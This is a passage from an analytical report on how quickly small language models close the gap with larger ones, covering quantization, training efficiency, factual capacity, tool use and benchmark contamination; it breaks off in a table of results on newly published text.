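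There seems to be no independent benchmark test of the 27-billion-parameter version. Sukthanker and Cameron, who work at Microsoft, tested smaller Bonsai models and found much larger losses. They were developing a rival method, but they ran all the models through the same tests. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Benchmark | Original (16-bit) | Ternary Bonsai | 1-bit Bonsai |
|---|---|---|---|
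| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.0 | 64.4 | 57.8 |
| MATH-500 | 96.9 | 83.7 | 71.8 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 71.2 | 24.4 | 12.6 |

The hardest test shows by far the largest loss. Sukthanker and Cameron found that very low-bit models often fail because they never finish their reasoning. The original Qwen3-1.7B finished its reasoning on 99% of attempts at MATH-500, while their two-bit versions in one comparison finished on 55 to 88%. Tests that score a single short answer don't detect this problem. When they left out parts of the compression method, the average on seven such tests barely changed, but the MATH-500 score fell by 6 to 15 points.

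Larger models tolerate compression better. With Sukthanker and Cameron's method, the two-bit model kept 30% of the original's AIME score at 1.7 billion parameters, 66% at 8 billion and 78% at 14 billion. PrismML's figures for the ternary 27-billion-parameter model are 94% and 97% on two years of the same competition. These are higher than this pattern would suggest, but possible, since the method and the base model are both different.

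Other small models show similar damage. In *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (2026), a ternary version had 1.3 to 1.46 times the original's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) report in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* that their 0.8-billion-parameter ternary model kept an average of 77% of the original's performance on ten benchmarks, losing more on specialist facts than on common sense.

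A compressed large model also has to compete with a smaller model stored in more bits. In Sukthanker and Cameron's tests, Qwen3-0.6B at 8 bits took 0.64 GB and scored 76% on MATH-500. Their best two-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B took 0.52 GB and scored 73%, and the ternary Bonsai took 0.46 GB and scored 46%. In *Qwen3.6 27B Binary/Ternary release by Prism-ML*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, one user compared both versions of Bonsai 27B with a 4-bit version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which took up roughly the same memory, and found Gemma faster and clearly better. This is one person's impression, but it fits the tests on smaller models.

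Most of the useful reduction in bits per weight has already happened. By PrismML's figures, going from 16 bits to an ordinary 4-bit version makes the file three times smaller with almost no loss of quality, and going on to the 1-bit version makes it another 4.5 times smaller with a noticeable loss. A weight stored separately needs at least one bit, so to go further developers would have to remove weights or make several share a value.

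Storing each parameter in fewer bits lets a home computer run larger models, but it doesn't reduce the parameter count in the running example. With the memory allowances Epoch AI used for the RTX 5090, the card could hold about 86 billion parameters at 2.125 bits each, instead of 40 billion. It still could not hold MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, whose 428 billion parameters would take 60 GB even at 1.125 bits each.

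### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had made training more efficient. They retrained small models with older components and measured how much more compute these needed to reach the same loss. Most individual changes, such as a newer optimiser or a different way of encoding word order, cut compute by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so all the changes together cut compute by a factor of only 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

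These gains were far too small to explain the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some inventions save more as training runs grow. They compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The models had about 1.6 million to 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, removing the main components added to transformers since 2017 made about the same difference at every scale.

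They then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between parameters and data cuts it by another factor of 3.7. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended models that were too large for their data, and the Chinchilla paper corrected this in 2022. The remaining inventions added a factor of about 2.6, for a total of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add, the first two changes, whose savings depend on scale, make up 88% of the extrapolated gains from 2017 to 2023.

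The calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the 352 considerably. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice and then the 2022 advice, which is unknown for many models.

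If the result is right, progress has been much slower for people with little compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 in about ten years, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to Moore's law. This applies to small training runs, not to every small model. A 40-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 300 times the level they used for 2023. Its developer therefore gets the full benefit of methods that work best at scale, but a university group training a much smaller model from scratch may not.

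Neither of the two big changes can happen again. Both came before February 2023, when the densing law's data begin, so they can't explain most of the shrinkage since then. That shrinkage must come more from longer training, better data and distillation, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Their study is therefore better evidence that progress comes in uneven steps than that models are about to stop shrinking.

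The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the advantage of transformers increases with compute, but their gain over dense transformers stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who extends the first trend would predict further gains even if nobody invented anything new.

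That 63% applies if the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If it only doubled each year, the same relationship would give about 27%. Slower growth in compute, whether because of energy, chip supply or regulation, would therefore reduce the measured gain from existing methods. It could also delay new methods, since one that helps only at large scale may look worthless in a small experiment. Small models would also gain less from distillation, because their teacher models would improve more slowly.

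### The compute needed for new ideas

There is some evidence that invention needs less compute than this suggests. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

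The transformer is on the list at about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, from experiments on machines with eight chips. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain at large scale to this invention, which took fairly little compute to discover. A slowdown in compute would not necessarily prevent another discovery like it, but a developer would still need large training runs to benefit fully.

Barnett's figures understate how much compute research uses in practice. They leave out failed experiments and later work that confirmed an idea at larger scale, and they don't cover closed laboratories or post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Counting innovations also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. On the other hand, researchers may have used more compute than they needed, since they might have designed less compute-intensive experiments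 if they had had less available.

The compute needed to develop new methods is also rising. Among innovations that took a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which only well-funded developers can afford. A compute shortage would then hold back new methods more than it would have when researchers were developing the methods used in today's small models.

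## Which abilities resist being put into a small model?

The methods that shrink models don't help equally with every ability. Models of a given size have improved quickly on science questions but hardly at all on factual recall. A model can often reason its way to the answer to a science question, but it can't deduce the year a particular bridge opened, so it has to store that year in its parameters.

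### How much a parameter can hold

Researchers measure the size of a fact in bits. Picking one of two equally likely options takes one bit, and picking one of 200 possible birthplaces takes log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, drawn at random from fixed lists. Judging by the length of those lists, the five attributes come to about 47 bits per person. The researchers trained language models from scratch on short biographies of these people, then used each model's accuracy to calculate how many bits it must have stored. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

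In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens, which have no pattern to learn and can only be memorised. They increased the amount of data until the number of memorised bits stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

The two figures differ partly because Morris and colleagues counted raw memorisation, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model can use to answer questions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers that had to memorise random labels, so capacity per parameter depends on the task. It may also depend on model size, since the capacities Morris and colleagues list are for models with at most 7 million parameters.

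The table applies these results to a model with 30 billion parameters.

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 108 billion bits (13.5 GB) |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 60 billion bits (7.5 GB) |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 30 billion bits (3.75 GB) |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, then compression to 4-bit weights | 0.7 | 21 billion bits (2.6 GB) |

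A 30-billion-parameter model could therefore hold at most about 13.5 GB, and 7.5 GB is a better guess for usable facts. The lower figure would cover nearly 1.3 billion of the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so the model could hold all of it four times over. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by other researchers that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters.

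The last row of the table probably overstates the loss for models run on today's home computers. Allen-Zhu and Li used one compression method on models that were already storing as much as they could, and a model with spare capacity should lose less.

Real training data also fall far short of these ideal conditions. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold with 100 exposures to each fact, but only 1.3-fold with 1,000. Marking the useful text, much as a web page carries the name of its site, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. Developers can therefore get more facts into a small model through repetition and better labelling. But going from 1 to 2 bits per parameter only doubles capacity, and there is no evidence of a further doubling.

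Mixtures of experts don't make the target in the running example any easier to match on facts. In the same experiments, a model with 32 experts used under 9% of its parameters for each token, yet a dense model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much factual knowledge. At that ratio, a 400-billion-parameter mixture of experts could hold nearly eight times as much as a 40-billion-parameter dense model.

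### Do newer models know more for their size?

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also contains a result about factual knowledge that has held up much better than its size estimates. The paper's author, Bojie Li of Pine AI, used language models and public databases to write 1,400 questions about facts such as when a museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on.

The questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. The tiers are based on the answers of six reference models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For instance, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six answered correctly.

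Li fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of total parameters for 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters (R² = 0.91). A tenfold increase in size adds 16 points of accuracy, mostly from the middle tiers. It adds only 7 points on the easiest tier but 30 on the fourth. A 40-billion-parameter model should therefore know most of the common facts that a 400-billion-parameter model knows, but many fewer of the moderately obscure ones.

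To find out whether this relationship changes over time, Li added release dates for 100 open models and fitted

A = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(N) + β₂t,

where A is the share of correct answers, N the number of parameters and t the release date in months. The value of β₁ in Li's calculation is 0.149.

The densing law implies a value for β₂. If capability density doubles every 3.5 months, a new model should perform like one from 3.5 months earlier with twice as many parameters. Doubling N adds β₁ × log₁₀(2) to A, so the gain per month at a fixed size should be

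β₂ = 0.149 × 0.301 / 3.5 ≈ 0.013.

Li reports a prediction of 0.0129, about 1.3 points a month. The measured value was 0.0013, a tenth of that, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033.

In the running example, a 40-billion-parameter model would catch up with a model ten times its size in about 12 months at the predicted rate. At the measured rate, it would take nearly ten years, or almost four even at the top of the interval.

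The comparison isn't exact, because the densing law tracks the best model at each date, while Li's regression tracks the average one. But the same kind of regression shows a gain of 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, so the method can detect progress.

### Can the flat trend be trusted?

Readers have good reason to be suspicious of this study. Li has said that he and his AI agents produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, and that nobody reviewed them before he posted the first version. He has since corrected the scoring and removed 89 ambiguous questions.

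The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Li dropped about 15% of them because a weaker reference model had answered correctly and a stronger one had not, which he took as a sign that the answer was ambiguous. It would sometimes be ambiguous, but a small model may also happen to have learned a fact that a larger one hasn't. Removing those cases makes knowledge look more dependent on size than it is, so the R² of 0.91 and the 16 points per tenfold increase are probably both too high.

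The filter seems less likely to have hidden progress over time. The larger reference models are at least as recent as the smaller ones, so the filter never compared a new small model with an old large one. An exaggerated β₁ would also exaggerate the densing law's prediction, but halving β₁ would lower the prediction only to about 0.0064, which is still nearly twice the top of the measured interval.

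Refusals could also hide progress, because newer models decline to answer more often and the current scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Benjamin and Lawrence, in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, analysed the first version of the data, which penalised wrong answers and therefore favoured models that decline. They found no clear improvement over time either. The trend stayed within 0.004 a month of zero when they allowed for differences between developers and between model families, and when they left out the open reference models. But those models had still influenced which questions were chosen. The trend on SimpleQA, a factual test that doesn't depend on Li's filter, is also nearly flat, but the data cover only ten models.

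Small models have probably gained few facts for their size since 2023, but the reason is less certain. Li is right that facts can't be compressed beyond a certain point, but that doesn't show that today's models have reached it. Developers have mostly tried to improve mathematics, programming and tool use, and may not have cared much about obscure facts, such as the founding dates of minor museums. A developer who did care could probably do somewhat better. As Benjamin and Lawrence point out, the densing law was never meant to cover factual recall, so Li's result limits the law's scope without refuting it.

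Reasoning at length doesn't help much here. Li compared 30 models with and without it and found an average gain of 2.3 points, but no benefit on the most obscure questions.

### Looking facts up

A small model doesn't need to store a fact that it can look up. A home computer can search the web or keep a large reference library on its disk, where storage is much cheaper than in graphics memory.

Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) gives some evidence of how much tools such as search help small models. The company published scores with and without such tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, for its LFM3-1.7B and several other small models.

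| Model | Parameters | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7 billion | 12.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7 billion | 16.4% | 17.5% |

Tools nearly doubled LFM3-1.7B's score and cut its deficit against Qwen3.5-9B from about 9 points to under 4. But they barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, and Qwen3.5-4B did slightly worse with them. Search seems to help mainly when developers have trained a model to use it well. The exam also requires a lot of reasoning, so it doesn't cleanly test whether search can replace stored facts. All of these models answered fewer than a fifth of the questions correctly.

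To benefit from search, a model also has to recognise when it doesn't know something. On AA-Omniscience, a factual test, LFM3-1.7B answered only 7% of the questions correctly, compared with 13% for Qwen3.5-9B, but it scored 93% for avoiding invented answers, compared with 53% for Qwen3.5-9B. A very small model can evidently learn to be cautious, which is encouraging for pairing one with a search engine.

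Search is less useful when the model lacks the knowledge needed to choose a query. For example, a model with no knowledge of a rare disease may not search for it when given a list of symptoms. Search results also take time to process and fill up the cache, so looking up ten facts is much slower than recalling them. Search can make up for a good part of the factual deficit, especially on direct questions, but there is little evidence that it makes up for all of it.

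### Long tasks on the command line

Agentic work depends less on memorised facts, because a model that controls a computer can look at files, run programs and read error messages. The main difficulty in this work is keeping a long task on course and noticing when something has gone wrong.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) studied this with tasks such as configuring a server or repairing a program from the command line. It compared a frontier model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which probably has about 750 billion parameters, with two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with extra training on such tasks. Each model made 32 separate attempts at every task, and an automatic test checked whether each attempt succeeded.

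On 100 easier tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded 72.8% of the time with one attempt and Tmax-9B 55.1%. When a task counted as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded, the rates were 92.0% and 84.0%, so the gap shrank from 17.7 points to 8.0. On 89 harder tasks, Tmax-9B solved 31.5% with one attempt and 61.8% with 32, about as many as GLM-5.2 solved with one. The small model can evidently solve many of these tasks, but not reliably.

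A user who has 32 attempts still needs to know which one worked. To test how well models can identify a successful attempt, Suvarna and colleagues gave all three models the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and asked them to rate each one. The table shows how often the top-rated attempt had succeeded.

| Who chose the attempt | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
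| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |

On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successful. Even with 32 attempts to choose from, it ended up with a working solution to only 54% of the easier tasks, compared with 73% for GLM-5.2 with a single attempt. Repeated attempts on a home computer require little except time and electricity, but they are much less useful if the model can't pick out the good ones.

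The small models also predicted their own success less accurately before starting a task. On the easier tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. This is a problem when a small model is meant to do the easy work and pass the hard work to a larger one, because it will keep too many of the hard tasks.

Size may not be the only cause. The extra training that produced Tmax-9B raised its success on one attempt from 42% to 55%, but improved its ability to recognise a working solution by only about one point. Developers could perhaps train that ability directly, as Suvarna and colleagues suggest. The models in this test also judged each attempt from a written record, without running any checks. A programmer who already has good automatic tests can use them to choose the best attempt, and the weakness then matters much less.

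The result doesn't apply directly to the running example. GLM-5.2 is probably around eighty times the size of the small models, while the running example involves only a tenfold difference, from 400 to 40 billion parameters, so the gap should be smaller. We also can't tell from a comparison at one date whether the gap in recognising solutions is closing. The result does give a reason to expect small models to take longer to match large ones on unsupervised tasks than on tasks where something else checks the answer.

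### Narrow tasks

Small models have already caught up with frontier models on some narrow tasks. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) studies relation extraction, in which a model identifies how the people, places or organisations in a text are connected. For instance, it might extract a person's birthplace from a sentence about their childhood.

Researchers trained five small models, with 360 million to 3 billion parameters, on examples of the task. They measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses relations or reports false ones. On general texts, a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 0.83, compared with 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

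The large models had no training on the task and no examples in the prompt, so they had to guess many of the conventions that the small model had learned. Christou and Tsoumakas acknowledge that the result doesn't mean small models are intrinsically stronger. The frontier models might well have done better with a few examples or more detailed instructions.

The lead was even larger on literary texts, where the best small models averaged 0.83 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.58. But GPT-4o labelled one of the two literary datasets, and a small model trained on such labels can learn GPT-4o's labelling patterns along with the task. On the other dataset, which people labelled, the lead was smaller, at 0.92 to 0.83.

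The recent efficiency trend also explains little of this kind of parity. RoBERTa, a much older type of model from 2019, also beat both frontier models after training on the same task. In the cleanest comparison between sizes within one model family, the larger model was only marginally better. A company with a well-defined task and enough labelled examples therefore doesn't need to wait for another halving of model size. But its success is almost no help in predicting when a 40-billion-parameter model will match a 400-billion-parameter one on tasks in general.

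### Strengths and weaknesses in one small model

LFM3-1.7B, which Liquid AI released on 27 October 2026, shows how unevenly a small model can improve. Its weights take about 1 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on a phone. The table compares it with the company's previous, larger model and two Alibaba models.

| Test | LFM2.5-2.6B | LFM3-1.7B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V4 (calling software tools correctly) | 56 | 71 | 55 | 63 |
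| WebArena-Verified (tasks on websites) | 3 | 38 | 22 | 29 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 0 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 58 | 63 | 76 | 80 |
| RULER (finding information in 128,000 tokens) | 1 | 66 | 85 | 87 |
| AA-Omniscience (share of facts recalled) | 9 | 7 | 16 | 13 |

These are all company figures, as the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp points out, and Liquid AI had an obvious interest in choosing tests that suited its model. There is a rough independent check on one of them. Liquid AI reported 18% for Qwen3.5-9B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Suvarna and colleagues got a fairly close result, 22%, with different software around the model.

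LFM3-1.7B beats a model more than five times its size at calling tools and using websites. Liquid AI trained it heavily for this, first on recorded examples of agents at work and then with reinforcement learning. ASCII.jp describes it as best suited to routine jobs such as sorting email, managing a calendar and extracting information from documents. It has 35% fewer parameters than the previous model and is far better with tools, but it recalls slightly fewer facts. We would expect this result if skill with tools can be compressed but factual knowledge mostly can't.

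The weakness on long texts probably has a different cause. Qwen3.5-4B scores almost as high as Qwen3.5-9B on RULER with half the parameters, so finding information in a long text doesn't seem to require a large model. To keep LFM3-1.7B fast on phones, Liquid AI gave only 6 of its 24 layers access to the whole text at once, while the others process only short stretches. A developer willing to accept a slower model could probably fix much of the weakness without adding parameters.

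## Do benchmarks overstate how far small models have caught up?

The lags and halving times above are based almost entirely on test scores, and a small model's score can approach a large model's for reasons other than ability. The large model may already be near the test's maximum score. The developer may have tuned the small model for that kind of test, or the small model's training data may have included the test questions.

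### Scores near the maximum

Suppose a small model improves from 80% to 96% on a test while a large one improves from 96% to 99.2%. The gap shrinks from 16 points to about 3, but the small model still makes five times as many mistakes as the large one.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how many benchmarks have stopped separating the best models. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which reflects the limited number of questions. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and 0.37 when they are one standard error apart. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

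That count is less certain than it looks. To stop very large tests from dominating, the index treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n, which increases the estimated uncertainty and makes a benchmark more likely to be classed as saturated. When the team used the real n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, though their ranking changed little.

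A saturated test can also hide differences that another test reveals. The five best coding models in Amin (2026), *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, scored within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but were spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond.

### The meek-models argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that "meek" models, those with small budgets, will eventually perform about as well as the best. They imagine two developers who each spend $1,000 training their first model. One keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Each year, cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the first developer and 14-fold for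 the second.

Loss depends on effective compute, C, as

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7. Since $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ FLOP at the start, the gap between the two developers after t years is

ΔL = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

The gap starts at zero, reaches a maximum of 0.20 after 3.3 years, and falls to 0.09 after ten. By then the second developer is spending about $336 million on a model, while the first is still spending $1,000. Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, puts the peak at roughly five years, but the paper's formula gives 3.3 with these constants. The gap in benchmark scores follows the same pattern, because scores rise as loss falls, along an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top.

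The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but those assumptions don't describe a home computer very well. The argument assumes a fixed training budget, whereas a home computer limits the number of parameters. A developer can spend more every year on training a 40-billion-parameter model, which should help it catch up faster. But the gains from overtraining are limited, so the model won't necessarily approach the same loss as a larger one.

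Gundlach and colleagues also model a user with a fixed budget for running models, for whom the gap closes much faster. But they assume that the size of model this user can afford grows ninefold a year, a figure they took from falling prices, which are a poor guide to size. They describe their real-world data as inconclusive. Models in a fixed price range had moved closer to the best models, but when the researchers compared models by parameter count, the gap appeared constant or growing. Under their theory, the gap for models with 7 billion parameters is widest around 2027, so even if the theory is right, it gives little reason to expect convergence within the next year or two.

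### The same assumptions without a ceiling

In the loss figures above, the difference between the two models halves between the peak and year ten, but the ratio of their losses above the 1.7 floor rises from 1.9 to 7.2. When a model is quite accurate, its error rate is roughly proportional to its loss above the floor. The cheap model would then make about seven times as many mistakes as the expensive one in year ten, even though their scores had moved closer together.

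Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out when this happens. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are among the paper's authors, so it is a revision of the earlier argument by the people who made it. They let P(C) be any measure of performance that rises smoothly with effective compute. If the cheap developer's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the expensive developer's by a larger factor, b, the gap after t years is

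P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀).

They call a measure "meek" if this gap always eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both models approach the same limit. A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), provided its growth is reasonably regular. A millionfold increase in compute, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP, raises log(log C) only from 3.8 to 4.1, so nearly any unbounded measure that people would use in practice is mighty. The ability scale behind the ECI is one example, since it rises with the logarithm of compute and the gap on it keeps growing.

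The paper's main illustration uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. For the developer with the growing budget, the horizon starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and doubles every seven months. The other developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. The time horizon has no upper limit, but the success rate on tasks of any fixed length can't exceed 100%. The table applies the paper's constants to both measures.

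| Years after March 2023 | Time horizon, growing budget | Time horizon, fixed budget | Success on 4-hour tasks, growing budget | Success on 4-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 24% | 11% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 71% | 28% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 4.9 hours | 95% | 55% |
| 8 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 99% | 79% |
| 10 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

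On 4-hour tasks, the gap in success rate reaches about 47 points in early 2028 and then closes. On 4-minute tasks, by the same calculation, it peaked at only about 10 points in early 2025. The gap in time horizon, however, never closes. After ten years, one model can do tasks that would take a person about seven working years, while the other can do tasks that would take less than two weeks.

The lag in months also grows. A developer who moves at 55% of the frontier's speed falls another 0.45 years behind every year, so the lag would be about 20 months by late 2026. Small models have been about 6 to 12 months behind on most measures, so their developers have done better than the fixed-budget assumption implies. Fogelson and colleagues present the figures as stylised estimates rather than forecasts, and warn that frontier models may pull ahead in the short term even on measures that eventually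 converge.

### Tuning to tests and leaked questions

Developers can tune a model to a test without seeing its questions, for instance by training it on similar problems or on the expected answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this benchmaxxing. It uses the term benchleaking for cases where the questions themselves enter the training data, so that the model can recall the answers.

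*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of how much leaked questions can help a small model. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another copy, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of those complete benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. A third reached 61.2% after training on 1.2 million clean examples, so clean data alone could raise scores further, but it took far more examples.

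Large-scale cheating may be hard to detect from scores alone. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models, including an 8-billion-parameter version deliberately trained on benchmark data. That version matched the scores of leading models without greatly exceeding them, and it did no worse than the uncontaminated versions on tasks that had leaked little. A forecaster therefore can't rule out contamination just because a model's scores look plausible and it performs normally on other tasks.

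Several audits have looked for the problem in released models. The most direct method is to change familiar questions slightly and see whether the score falls. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does this with 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder, and the comparison includes no closed model, so the drop doesn't prove that open models' scores are more inflated than those of closed models.

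Other evidence from the same paper is harder to explain innocently. One command-line task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the exact figures may be off.

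The paper also tests four base models by letting them continue writing after they have answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems with their official solutions. The other three models reproduced much less of most tests, though Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74% of HumanEval.

| Base model | Average over 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
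|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The adjustment drops ERNIE from first place to last and puts its HumanEval score under 4%. That is too harsh as an estimate of ability, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. But the original ranking can't be trusted either. Contamination also affected the four models by different amounts, so a forecaster can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every open model's score.

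Contamination affects closed models too. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and found signs of contamination in 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions. On a separate sample of 100 questions, rewording the questions to use indirect references lowered accuracy by 7 points on average, and by about 20 points in law and ethics. Some of that drop probably occurred because the new wording was harder. If the frontier model's score is inflated as much as the small model's, the measured gap between them may still be about right.

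### Public and private tests

Private benchmarks can help show whether the inflation is unequal, because developers can't easily train on questions they have never seen. One comparison of open and closed models uses 17 benchmarks, 9 public and 8 private. For each benchmark, it takes a series of scores, usually 5 points apart, and measures how many months after the first closed model the first open model reached each score. From about 110 such measurements, it estimates that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

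Tuning and leaks are a likely reason for the difference, but there are others:

- The private tests cover different skills. All three benchmarks in the comparison's "reasoning" category, which has the longest lag, are private.
- People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models, so that the developer doesn't see the questions. Faulty hosting can lower the scores.
- Some of the private tests weren't fully hidden from closed developers. OpenAI had access to much of FrontierMath, for instance, which could make the lag look too long.

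The public data have weaknesses too, since developers report many of the scores themselves. The factor of nearly two is therefore a rough estimate, and it covers open models of all sizes. If it also held for small models alone, a lag of 6 to 12 months on public tests would mean roughly 11 to 22 months on private ones, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, so they could easily have missed a difference. Saturation is also a different problem from inflated scores. A private test saturates when the best models really can answer its questions, and until then its scores can still be more trustworthy than those from a public test.

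### Small models on new text

A test can also avoid leaks by using material that didn't exist when developers trained the models. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how well 80 base models, most of them small, predicted 7,000 pieces of text published in July 2026, including news, fiction, scientific papers and code. A model that predicts text better can compress it further, so the score is the compressed size as a percentage of the original, and lower is better.

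| Base model | Parameters | All text | News | Computer science papers | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 billion | 6.79 | 8.01 | 7.35 | 5.08 |
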